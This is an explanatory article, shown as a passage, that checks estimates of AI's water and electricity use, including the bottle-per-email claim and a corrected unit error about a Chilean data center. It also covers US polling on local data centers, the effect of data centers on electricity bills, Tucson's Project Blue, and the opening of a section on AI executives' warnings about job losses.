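The best-known claim about AI and water is that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write one short email. That figure is about 35 to 500 times too high for an ordinary reply today, depending on which newer estimate is right. A second claim, from a widely read book, is that one planned data center could have used a thousand times as much water as a Chilean community of 88,000 people. That figure was about a thousand times too high because a government document gave the wrong unit.

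### From 30 replies per bottle to one email

The bottle claim goes back to Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who studies computing's water use. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from his group, estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, consumed 500 milliliters (ml) of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length replies. These were replies of 150 to 300 words to messages of up to 800 words.

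The calculation multiplies the energy for a reply by two rates. The on-site rate is the water that a data center evaporates for each kilowatt-hour its servers use, which averaged 0.55 liters at Microsoft's American data centers. The off-site rate is the water that power plants consume for each kilowatt-hour they generate, on average 3.14 liters in the United States. A data center also needs electricity for cooling and other equipment, so the researchers raised the off-site part by 17%:

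water = energy × (on-site rate + 1.17 × off-site rate).

The original estimate is based on 4 watt-hours per reply, which gives 2.2 ml of water on-site at the data center and 14.7 ml off-site at power plants. The total is 16.9 ml, or about 30 replies to a bottle. Even in this estimate, power plants accounted for 87% of the water.

The range of 10 to 50 replies comes mainly from differences between places. A reply took 7.6 ml of water in Texas and 47.5 ml in Washington State, which gets most of its electricity from dams. Li and colleagues followed a common convention and counted water that evaporates from the reservoirs behind those dams. Critics object that a reservoir loses the same amount of water whether or not a data center buys the electricity.

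By August 2024, news reports had begun to omit the range. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech firms conceal water and power demands of AI computing* (2024) reported that ChatGPT used a bottle "in as few as 10 queries", which was true only of the location with the highest water use per query in the paper. In September, The Washington Post published a new calculation by Ren, which estimated that GPT-4 used 519 ml of water to write a 100-word email. That was about 30 times the average figure for GPT-3, even though the email was shorter than the reply assumed for GPT-3.

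According to Deseret News (2026), the Post then calculated that if 16 million Americans each had ChatGPT write one email a week, the emails would use 435 million liters of water a year, as much as all Rhode Island households use in a day and a half.

### How 4 watt-hours became 140

In *I might have found the specific way*, Andy Masley, a former physics teacher who writes about AI and the environment, explains where the increase probably came from. The Post's figure was based on the email using 140 watt-hours, 35 times the energy Li and colleagues had assumed for GPT-3.

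Dividing 519 ml by 140 watt-hours gives 3.7 liters per kilowatt-hour, almost exactly the sum of the paper's two American rates (0.55 + 3.14 = 3.69). At Washington State's rates, 140 watt-hours comes to about 1.5 liters, which fits a Tom's Hardware headline from the same week about "up to 3 bottles of water". So the method had hardly changed, and nearly all the increase came from the energy figure. The table applies the same two rates to three energy figures.

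| Energy per reply | On-site water | Off-site water | Total | Replies per 500 ml bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 Wh (the Post, GPT-4) | 77 ml | 440 ml | 517 ml | 1 |
| 4 Wh (the 2023 paper, GPT-3) | 2.2 ml | 12.6 ml | 14.8 ml | 34 |
| 0.3 Wh (recent estimates for a short chat reply) | 0.2 ml | 0.9 ml | 1.1 ml | 450 |

The middle row is slightly below the paper's 16.9 ml because it leaves out the 17% for overhead. Some researchers use a higher off-site rate of 4.35 liters per kilowatt-hour, which would raise every total by about a third.

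Generating an email cannot plausibly have used 140 watt-hours. Masley points out that the servers GPT-4 ran on drew about 10 kilowatts, so using that much energy would have required a whole server to run for 50 seconds on that email alone. But a server handles many people's requests at once and generates each reply in a few seconds.

Ren has not published the calculation behind the 140 watt-hours, but a podcast interview contains some clues. Ren said that writing two emails with GPT-4 took enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile, which is about 137 watt-hours per email. Ren had scaled up estimates for smaller open models to GPT-4's rumored 1.8 trillion parameters. Ren's team had estimated that one of those models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3-70B, used 17 watt-hours to write 500 words. At that rate, a 150-word email would take 5.1 watt-hours, and a model 26 times as large would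 take about 133.

If Ren did calculate it this way, several mistakes compounded one another. According to the leak that gave GPT-4's size, the model used only about 280 billion of its parameters for each token, so scaling by its full size made the estimate about six times too high. Masley thinks Ren's team also overestimated how much extra energy a longer reply takes, by a factor of 1.5. The Post may have added another factor of 1.5 by applying a figure for 100 to 200 words to an email of 100. The largest error probably came from using measurements of Llama that researchers had made on a test system, because Oviedo and colleagues found that this kind of estimate was 4 to 20 times too high. Multiplied together, these factors would make the figure 54 to 270 times too high, and the email would take between 0.5 and 2.6 watt-hours.

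That range is less certain than the multiplication makes it seem. OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's size, and Masley acknowledges that the errors are not fully independent, so multiplying them may count some error twice.

But other evidence suggests that the bottle figure was far too high. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion queries a day in 2025, which at 519 ml each would have used about 470 billion liters of water a year. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes a Harvard estimate that 472 large American data centers together use only about 300 billion liters a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. Some of ChatGPT's computing takes place abroad, but those data centers also run much of the rest of the internet.

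### Current estimates for a reply

Companies' own figures for on-site water use are close to the last row of the table. Google says the median Gemini text prompt uses 0.26 ml, or about five drops. According to WIRED, Sam Altman said the average ChatGPT query uses one-fifteenth of a teaspoon, or about 0.33 ml.

Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, objects that Google left out the water used by power plants. The criticism is fair, since most of the water is used off-site. At the average rate for American power plants, the 0.24 watt-hours that Google reports for the prompt would add about 0.75 ml, for a total of about 1 ml. Google's figure therefore covers only about a quarter of the water, but the total is still about a five-hundredth of a bottle.

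Ren told Deseret News that the Post's number, then two years old, cannot describe today's chatbots, and that "it's just never correct to say, 'AI uses this much water,'" because models and settings differ so much. According to Masley, who described their emails in May 2026, Ren now estimates that an average chatbot reply uses about 15 ml of water, roughly 5 ml of it on-site.

Ren's new estimate of 15 ml is about a thirty-fifth of the Post's figure but about 14 times the 1.1 ml in the table. At 3.7 liters per kilowatt-hour, 15 ml corresponds to about 4 watt-hours, which is too much for a short chat reply but close to recent estimates for a reasoning model's answer. The 15 ml and 1.1 ml figures may therefore describe different mixes of use.

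Ren and Masley also describe the change differently. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley said that Ren "no longer agrees with the statistic at all". Ren's own words to Deseret News mean only that the figure is out of date, not that it was wrong in 2024. The server calculation suggests that it was already wrong then.

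Even at the wrong figure of 519 ml each, AI replies would add little to one person's water use. *The AI water issue is fake* (Willison, 2025) quotes Masley's figure that the average American's way of life consumes 422 gallons, or about 1,600 liters, of fresh water a day. Thirty replies a day would add 0.002% to that at 1.1 ml each, 0.03% at 15 ml, and 1% at 519 ml.

A bottle of water is a reasonable guess for a long task given to a coding agent, but not for an email. The estimate of 150 watt-hours for one agent task, though very uncertain, comes to about 550 ml of water at the same rates.

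### The planned data center in Cerrillos

The second claim comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). The book describes how residents of Cerrillos, a municipality near Santiago, opposed a data center that Google wanted to build there. It said the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's roughly 88,000 residents combined.

Hao used figures from two documents. According to Google's environmental filing, the data center could use 169 liters of drinking water a second, or 5.33 billion liters a year. A government document put the residents' use in 2019 at about 5.1 million liters. Dividing 5.33 billion by 5.1 million gives about 1,045.

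In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) noticed that the second figure was impossible. Spread over 88,000 people, 5.1 million liters a year is about 0.16 liters a day each, which is less than a person needs to drink. Masley guessed that someone had recorded cubic meters as liters. A cubic meter is 1,000 liters, so the residents would have used about 5.1 billion liters a year, or 159 liters a day each.

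Hao replied in November 2025 and published a correction on December 17. Hao (2025) explains that the government document had the heading "litros" (liters) above figures in cubic meters. She took responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense. The corrected ratio is 1.045, and the book now says the data center could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos.

Hao also corrected a passage about AI's water use worldwide. The book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027, directly after a sentence about using drinking water for cooling. The projection came from Li and colleagues, who had given that figure (4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters) for water withdrawal, most of it by power plants that return the water to its source. They projected that AI would consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters, about a tenth as much. Data centers would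 account for less than 3% of the withdrawal. The new text refers to water "use" and mentions electricity generation as well as cooling.

Masley praised the corrections, but he and Hao still disagree about the 169 liters a second. That was the most the facility could draw, and Masley argues that data centers normally use much less. Google's site in The Dalles, Oregon, was allowed to draw about as much and used about 20% of that over a year. At that rate, the Chilean data center would have used about a fifth as much water as the residents of Cerrillos. Masley also compares the data center's use with that of the whole local water system, which serves about 650,000 people, and concludes that demand would have risen by about 3%.

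Hao answers that there is no accepted method for estimating how much less water than its maximum an unbuilt data center will use, so any percentage would be speculation. She adds that companies can ask for more water later. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked to increase permitted water use at three existing data centers by 48%, citing hotter weather.

Masley is probably closer on annual use. One site in Oregon is weak evidence, but *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of American data centers that Ren co-wrote, assumes that a data center needs capacity for 4.5 times its average daily use. That would put average use at 22% of the maximum. The maximum still matters to the people who run the water system, because they must be able to supply that much on the hottest day. In Cerrillos, the maximum would have been about a tenth of what the whole system delivers on an average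 day.

The facility never opened. WIRED reports that Google halted the project after a court ordered the company to reconsider how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Chile had been in drought for well over a decade, and WIRED's Molly Taft argues that a plan for a single building to use as much water as a whole municipality would be serious even with the corrected figures.

### Is the water issue fake?

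Errors like these have led some people to dismiss the subject. In his best-known essay, *The AI water issue is fake*, Masley calculates that American data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, or about 0.2% of what the country consumed.

Deseret News cites another estimate, from the University of Georgia, of 449 million gallons a day in 2021. Such totals depend heavily on how researchers count the water used by power plants, but all are well under 1% of national use. They also cover all online services, not just AI.

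The best reply to this argument is that the country has no "national reservoir", as Ren (2026) told Vermont's legislature in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*. Ren said that data centers mostly get drinking water from municipal systems. The United States has about 50,000 of these systems, most of them small. Electricity can travel between states through the grid, but moving water over long distances is much harder.

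Han and colleagues used company reports to estimate how much water data centers take on-site. The ranges in the table reflect slower and faster industry growth.

| | 2024 | 2030, at today's water efficiency | 2030, if water use per kilowatt-hour falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily withdrawal (million gallons) | 68–79 | 223–402 | 118–214 |
| Share of all public water withdrawals | 0.2% | 0.6–1.1% | 0.3–0.6% |
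| Capacity needed for peak days (million gallons a day) | 306–357 | 1,003–1,809 | 533–961 |

Data centers evaporate about three-quarters of the water they withdraw, while other users of public water consume about 12% and return the rest. Data centers' share of public water consumption in 2030 is therefore higher than their share of withdrawals, at 4% to 7% with today's efficiency and 2% to 4% with the improvement.

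The last row is the most important for local water systems. Many newer data centers cool with outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather, when everyone else uses more water too. One planned facility in Wisconsin would use about 23,000 gallons on an average day but asked for 700,000 gallons of daily capacity. In Iowa, a data center that uses little water in cool months was still its water utility's largest customer in 2024 and 2025. The local system has to build enough pipes and treatment plants to meet peak demand, even if that extra capacity goes unused for most of the year.

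Some places cannot meet that peak. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water". An Indiana district is adding 25 million gallons a day of supply, 8 million of which will go to one data center. The data center may be unable to run at full capacity until the water arrives in 2031.

Location also affects how much harm the same amount of water use does. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites research that weighted data centers' water use by local water scarcity. The West and Southwest had about 20% of the country's servers but around 70% of the industry's scarcity-weighted water footprint.

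Poor disclosure makes it hard for residents to judge a particular project. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* notes that fewer than a third of data center operators measure how efficiently they use water. Most companies that publish anything give only annual totals, often for all their sites together, and these totals hide peaks in water use. According to WIRED, a city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months in 2022 to keep a Google data center's water use secret, arguing that it was a trade secret. Google began publishing figures for its data centers after the lawsuit.

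Power plants also use water, and account for roughly three-quarters of the 300 billion liters in the Harvard estimate. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied data centers' energy use for more than 25 years, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks this water should not count toward a data center's footprint, because people rarely count it for other industries. That is a good reason not to compare a data center's total with another industry's on-site use, but a weaker one for leaving the water out of planning, since new demand for electricity can still strain a river near a power plant.

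Koomey told Deseret News that generating the extra electricity for air cooling may take more water than air cooling saves. A company can therefore advertise a data center that uses almost no water while increasing total water use.

Comparisons with other industries can mislead in the same way. Defenders of data centers often point out that a hamburger takes 660 gallons of water by one estimate, and an industry group has compared data centers favorably with golf courses. Han and colleagues object that the hamburger figure includes rain that falls on crops, and that less than 2% of the water used to produce the meat may come from public systems. About 10% or less of the water used on golf courses is drinkable. Such comparisons can put the water used for one chatbot message in perspective, but they do not show whether a town can supply enough water for a particular data center.

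The local problem also has limits. Han and colleagues estimate that the new water capacity data centers will need by 2030 is worth around $10 billion, or up to $58 billion if the industry grows fast without becoming more efficient. They call this modest compared with the industry's overall investment, and companies have already paid for some upgrades and committed up to $400 million in Louisiana. However, finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years, even when there is money for it. Most of the American cases they describe involve expensive construction, refused requests or higher bills, not households running out of water.

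Masley is therefore right that nobody needs to feel guilty about the water a chatbot message uses, and that data centers use a small share of the nation's water. But the problem is not "fake", because data centers can exhaust a county's spare water capacity. Koomey, who thinks people tend to exaggerate the environmental effects of computing, told WIRED that data centers' water use is still not something "you can just hand-wave" away. Efficiency gains alone will not solve the problem, because total water use can rise even as each reply uses less.

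### How the errors and corrections spread

Two days after the Post's article, TechRepublic repeated the bottle claim in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024). Fortune used it in early 2025 while covering the California wildfires. Masley lists about a dozen outlets in all that repeated it, including the fact-checking site Snopes, and reports that hundreds of popular short videos and images did too. The Post had explained that much of the water was used off-site, but people who saw only its graphic could easily think the data center used all of it.

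Ren's revision has not spread nearly as widely. Masley's post made it public in May 2026, and the interviews in Deseret News and for Carnegie followed. In June, Fadilpasic reported as a "new finding" in *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* (2026) that a single GPT-3 query uses 500 ml of water. The figure came from the paper by Li and colleagues, which gives that amount for 10 to 50 replies. Five days later, Space Daily put the claim of a bottle per email in the headline of *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (2026), but warned in the summary that such estimates have wide ranges.

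The Cerrillos error appeared in fewer places than the bottle claim, mainly Hao's book and interviews in which she repeated the comparison. Hao corrected it about a month after her first reply to Masley. She could check the figure against a document and change the text herself, while no single author could withdraw the bottle claim from all the articles and videos that had repeated it. Hao announced the correction publicly, and WIRED covered it. But copies already sold still contain the old figure, and nobody has measured how many of their readers know about the change.

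It is also unclear how many Americans believe either claim. In May 2023, before the Post's article, only 10% said they had heard a version of the bottle claim. Its later spread may have contributed to the rise in concern about AI's environmental impact between 2025 and 2026, though the claim had already been circulating for a year when AP-NORC first measured that concern.

People may also have disliked AI before they objected to its water use. Taft argues in WIRED that people are angry about AI's water use because they do not think AI is worth it. If so, a lower estimate of that use might not change their minds.

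## Opposition to data centers near people's homes

In late 2025, Americans were roughly evenly split on whether they would accept a data center in their area, and many had no opinion. By October 2026, about two-thirds opposed building new ones anywhere in the country. Opponents often say their main worry is electricity bills. Data centers have raised bills in parts of the East and Midwest, but they do not explain most of the recent increases elsewhere.

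### How opinion changed in a year

In a December 2025 poll by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned firm, most respondents had heard little or nothing about data centers (Aton, 2025, *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds*). When asked about building one in their own community, 36% were in favor, 32% were against and 32% were unsure.

In January 2026, Pew Research Center asked 8,512 adults how much they had heard about data centers, and 25% said a lot, 50% a little and 25% nothing at all (*How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*, 2026). In a Politico poll that month, about a quarter of respondents did not know what a data center was or got its main function wrong. Plautz and Marshall's *What do people know about data centers?* (2026) reports that 15% chose answers such as a phone factory or a place where the public plays virtual reality games. Some of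 those people were probably clicking carelessly.

Three pollsters have since repeated their questions about local construction. The figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), and NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), which reports the results for the climate news company Heatmap.

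| Pollster | Respondents | Opposed at first (%) | Opposed later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | Adult citizens | 49 (Feb.–March 2026) | 61 (June–July 2026) |
| Emerson | Likely voters | 42 (Dec. 2025) | 63 (July 2026) |
| Heatmap | Registered voters | 42 (Aug. 2025) | 75 (Aug. 2026) |

Annenberg's surveys are the strongest evidence of the three because they used random samples. The 12-point rise is well above the margin of error of about 5 points for the change. Heatmap also asked its question in February, when 51% were opposed, and in May, when 70% were, so most of the change came in the first half of 2026.

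In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, about two-thirds of respondents opposed new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities. In November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a lower figure for local opposition among voters, but one poll by a different company is not evidence that opposition has started to fall.

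News coverage and politics are more likely causes of the rise than a growing dislike of AI. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. By August, Heatmap had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers. New York's governor paused state environmental permits for up to a year in July, and candidates across the country campaigned on the issue. Politicians were responding to public anger, but they also told many people about data centers for the first time.

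Few of the people giving these opinions knew of a data center near their home. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports a survey in which 23% thought there might be one nearby, including the 8% who were sure. Pew estimates that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, so many people who live near one seem not to know it.

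In the Politico poll, 53% of people living within a mile of a data center would support another, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles away. Living near one may reassure people, but data centers may also tend to be built where residents are more open to development.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area. Annenberg found 49% opposed at about the same time. Both polls used random samples, but only Annenberg gave people the option of neither supporting nor opposing construction.

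Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) found 27% support, compared with Annenberg's 21%. Gallup offered no middle answer, and its opposition figure was 22 points higher than Annenberg's, while support was only 6 points higher. People without a firm opinion seem to lean heavily against data centers when they have to choose, though on AI in general, people with mixed feelings more often chose the favorable answer. Part of the gap between the two polls may come from Gallup's wording, which described the data center as supporting AI.

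Support for data centers depends on their stated purpose. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports on an August 2026 survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants more data centers. In the survey, 42% were in favor of building more in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% were against. For training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% against. The 42% were the largest group but not a majority, although the foundation describes them as one.

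In the same survey, 46% opposed a new data center in their own community and 26% supported one. In Politico's January poll, half of respondents supported building more data centers in the country, but only 37% supported one within three miles of home. A politician could cite the national figure as public approval even if most people living near a proposed site did not want the project.

Politico also asked about a push by President Trump to develop AI by building data centers. Support among Kamala Harris voters was 28%, down from 49% when the question mentioned neither Trump nor AI. Because the new question added both, the poll can't show how much of the drop was due to each.

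Pew reports that 38% of all adults thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026) gives 50% from the same survey because it leaves out people who had never heard of data centers and were not asked the question.

Gallup's comparison with nuclear power avoids many of these problems because Gallup asked the same people two similarly worded questions. 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, 18 points fewer than opposed a data center. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. But the nuclear question mentioned providing electricity for the country, which more people may consider useful than supporting AI.

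### Differences between the parties

Democrats are more opposed than Republicans, but the gap varies. The table gives Gallup and Annenberg percentages for local construction by party.

| Survey | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March: favor | 23 | 24 | 34 |
| Gallup, March: oppose | 75 | 74 | 63 |
| Annenberg, June–July: oppose | 69 | 53 | 54 |

A July Politico poll found much less opposition, at 53% among Harris voters and 33% among Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Politico asked about sites within three miles of home and, at least in January, many respondents neither supported nor opposed them. So Republicans are less opposed than Democrats, but whether most Republicans are opposed depends on how the question is asked.

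The parties agree more on what the government should do. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's July 2026 survey, most Americans, regardless of party, supported making data centers pay for grid upgrades and use clean energy. Most also supported limiting the number of new facilities, which doesn't necessarily mean they want a ban.

### The reasons people give

In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their position in their own words. Issues & Insights' *Americans Fear Higher Costs, Strains On Electricity Grid, From Data Centers* describes a summer poll of 1,463 adults, most of whom were not necessarily opponents, that asked which one effect of a nearby data center would concern them most. These were the main answers, in percent:

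| Concern | Gallup: opponents, own words | Issues & Insights: all adults, one choice |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | About 20, including other economic harms | 37 |
| Energy use or strain on the grid | 18 | 21 |
| Water use | 18 | 13 |
| Pollution, including noise | 16 | 14, described as noise and environmental impacts |
| Quality of life, including traffic and land | 22 | No figure |

Electricity comes first on the Issues & Insights list, but two of the answers people could choose were about electricity. People's concerns were more varied when they used their own words. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports that half of the opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned the use of resources, which included farmland and forests as well as energy and water. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

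AP-NORC similarly found that most adults were at least somewhat concerned about local electricity prices, water supplies and power outages, but that half thought data centers would be at least somewhat beneficial for jobs and technological progress.

The reasons people give for opposing data centers may not be the ones that matter most to them. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere's November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 people. Two-thirds expected a data center to raise local electricity prices. Support for a data center was 36 points higher among people who expected it to lower prices than among those who expected it to raise them.

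That difference fell by about half once Ansolabehere accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other belief. But this result is partly circular, because people who dislike a project for any reason are likely to say it would make their community a worse place to live.

Some researchers think people who oppose data centers are really objecting to AI. In a survey experiment at the University of Virginia, researchers compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judged the other facilities on their own merits but treated a data center as a stand-in for the AI industry. People also support data centers for AI less than those for banking, which fits this explanation.

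Annenberg's results fit less well with the idea that opposition mainly reflects people's views of AI. Only 29% of people who used AI many times a month expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of non-users. Yet 60% of those frequent users opposed a local data center, almost as many as the 64% of non-users. Dislike of AI probably adds to opposition, but many people who like AI also do not want a large industrial building nearby.

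In Pew's January survey, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. This suggests that opposition isn't simply a result of knowing little about data centers, although people who have heard more may be better informed or may only have read more bad news. The evidence on education is mixed. Emerson found opposition at 79% among people with postgraduate degrees and 37% among those with a high school degree, but Gallup found hardly any difference by education.

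### How much electricity data centers use

In a December 2024 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption, up from 1.9% in 2018. The laboratory projected that the share would rise to between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Its newer forecast is for a share of up to 11.8% by 2030.

The projections are uncertain. Developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site, so adding up their requests counts some projects more than once. Chip shortages or delays in connecting to the grid could slow construction, and more efficient chips could reduce the electricity each task uses.

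Even so, most forecasters expect data centers' power demand to grow quickly. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expects it to rise from 34.7 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 100 in 2035. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### Whether data centers raise household bills

Electricity prices rose 6.7% in 2025, according to federal data that Plautz and Marshall cite, and 6.1% in the year to April 2026, nearly double the overall inflation rate. Data centers were spreading at the same time, but that alone does not show that they caused the increases.

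A new data center can lower or raise other customers' bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents for each. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $100 million to the utility's annual costs, the average price falls to 9.2 cents, because the utility spreads its existing costs over more sales. If serving it adds $400 million, the price rises to 11.7 cents.

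This example assumes that everyone pays the same price. In practice, state regulators decide how much of a utility's costs each type of customer pays. They can require a data center to pay for its own power line, or to keep paying for a power plant even if the data center closes early. Without such rules, households may have to pay for equipment built for a data center that has closed.

Households already pay some of these costs. According to NationofChange, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, analyzed 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 in seven states served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The projects' sole purpose was to connect data centers. They cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95% of that went into the charges that all retail customers pay. Those customers include businesses and data centers, so households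 will pay only part of the total. Utilities also recover such costs over decades.

Scarce generating capacity has had a larger effect. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners promise that their plants will be available when demand is highest. PJM pays the same price for every offer it accepts, set where supply meets demand. When demand grows faster than supply, that price rises for all capacity, including the capacity that serves people who have never used AI.

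The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the resulting $14.7 billion cost. The data centers' share comes to about $140 for the year for each of the roughly 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it. Plant closures and stricter rules on how much capacity a plant could offer also pushed the price up. In the following auction, the price reached a cap of about $329.

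Elsewhere, price increases seem to have had other causes. In a 2025 study of electricity prices between 2019 and 2024, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found that states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, as in the first version of the invented example. The main reasons for higher prices included replacing old poles and wires, storm damage, natural gas prices and, in California, the cost of preventing and paying for wildfires.

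The study ended before the sharp rise in PJM's capacity price reached customers. But Matthew DeCourcey of the consulting firm Charles River Associates reached a similar conclusion in a later report. He told Politico that data centers had not yet driven up prices nationally, although there was evidence that they had in PJM.

Individual electricity bills can't show how much data centers add to household costs. At an event in Oneonta, New York, in August 2026, a resident blamed data centers for a bill that had risen from $250.13 in October 2025 to $528.57 in July 2026. Data centers may have contributed, but the weather differs between those months, and the two totals don't separate the price of electricity from the amount the household used. New York is also outside the PJM grid region.

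Most people do not mainly blame data centers for their rising energy bills. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (2026) reports that three-quarters of adults said their home energy costs had gone up in recent years. Of those, 64% said a major reason was that utilities want to make more money. Most also called data centers at least a minor reason, a belief that is reasonable in the area served by the grid operator PJM but doubtful in many other places.

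It is also reasonable to expect higher bills in the future. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that the centers were paying their share of costs. But the commission estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household bill from the state's largest utility by 2040.

An increase of that size could matter politically. When Politico asked people to imagine that a local data center would add $10 a month to their bills, support for building it fell by half. Several large technology companies have signed a pledge to secure their own power, which would protect households if regulators enforced it. But a company that buys electricity from an existing plant leaves less for everyone else, so the pledge would help most if companies paid for new plants.

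### A small amount per query and a large total

A data center uses a great deal of electricity even though each chatbot query uses very little. A one-gigawatt data center running at full power would use 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as 830,000 average American households. That would be enough for 80 billion ordinary chatbot queries at 0.3 watt-hours each.

ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion queries a day in 2025. If all of them had been ordinary text queries, they would have used about 0.27 billion kilowatt-hours over the year, less than 0.2% of what American data centers used in 2023. Chat therefore accounts for only a small part of data centers' electricity use. The rest goes to other online services, training AI models and heavier uses of AI.

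People often use one of these facts to argue about the other. For example, Axios' 2024 story on national power demand highlighted the "ten times" claim, so readers could easily conclude that their own questions were a major cause of the growth. The opposite mistake is to tell residents near a planned data center not to worry because a query uses little energy, when their local utility has to supply the whole building.

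Giving up chatbots would hardly change a household's electricity bill, but a state regulator's decision about who pays for a new power line could affect the bills of every household in the area, including those that never use AI.

### Project Blue in Tucson

In June 2025, the government of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3 to 2 to sell and rezone 290 acres outside Tucson for a data center called Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted Tucson to annex the land so the site could get city water. County officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and would not say which company would use the buildings. In July, the local news site Arizona Luminaria published a county memo that identified the company as Amazon's cloud computing business.

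Beale told residents that it would invest $3.6 billion, create 180 permanent jobs and return as much water to the area as the project consumed. It offered to pay for an 18-mile pipeline so the data center could cool its computers with treated wastewater instead of drinking water. Tucson Electric Power, the local utility, said the project would cover its own costs.

Hundreds of people came to public meetings, and most who spoke opposed the project. They feared it would strain the desert city's water supply and raise their electricity bills. Many were also angry about the secrecy. The utility had asked regulators that June for a rate increase of about 14%, which made its assurances harder to believe.

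City documents supported some of these fears, showing that the data center would use drinking water for about two years, until the pipeline was ready. At full size, the project would need around 1,900 acre-feet of water a year, or about 620 million gallons. Treated wastewater would have spared the drinking supply, but Tucson also uses that wastewater for parks and to keep the Santa Cruz River flowing.

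The fear about bills was harder to check. The utility had requested the 14% increase to pay for investments it had already made, so Project Blue was not the cause. Whether the data center would raise bills later depended on its electricity contract, which state regulators had not yet ruled on.

On August 6, 2025, the city council voted unanimously against the project. Beale kept the county land and switched to a design that cooled the computers without evaporating water but was likely to need more electricity. Amazon later withdrew because of local concerns about the water needed for cooling, according to Caltech. The residents had kept the project off the city's water system, but they had not stopped it. In December 2025, state regulators approved the contract for Tucson Electric Power to supply the first phase.

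## Company leaders' warnings that AI will take jobs

Some of the most alarming predictions about AI and jobs have come from the leaders of AI companies. In 2025 and early 2026, several warned that AI would soon do much of the work of office staff, but by June 2026 most had become more optimistic. The warnings cannot have caused most of the public's fear of job losses, because nine months before the best-known warning, nearly two-thirds of Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The warnings may have contributed to the rise in that fear since then.

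### What the leaders said

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on May 28, 2025, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

Amodei reasoned that companies were using AI mainly to help people with their work, but would soon use it to do the work itself. Axios described a possible scenario in which employers would stop creating new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace workers with AI agents. The public would not notice until it was too late to prepare.

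*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces Amodei's later statements. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* collects statements by other leaders. The table combines these statements with two from the Axios article.

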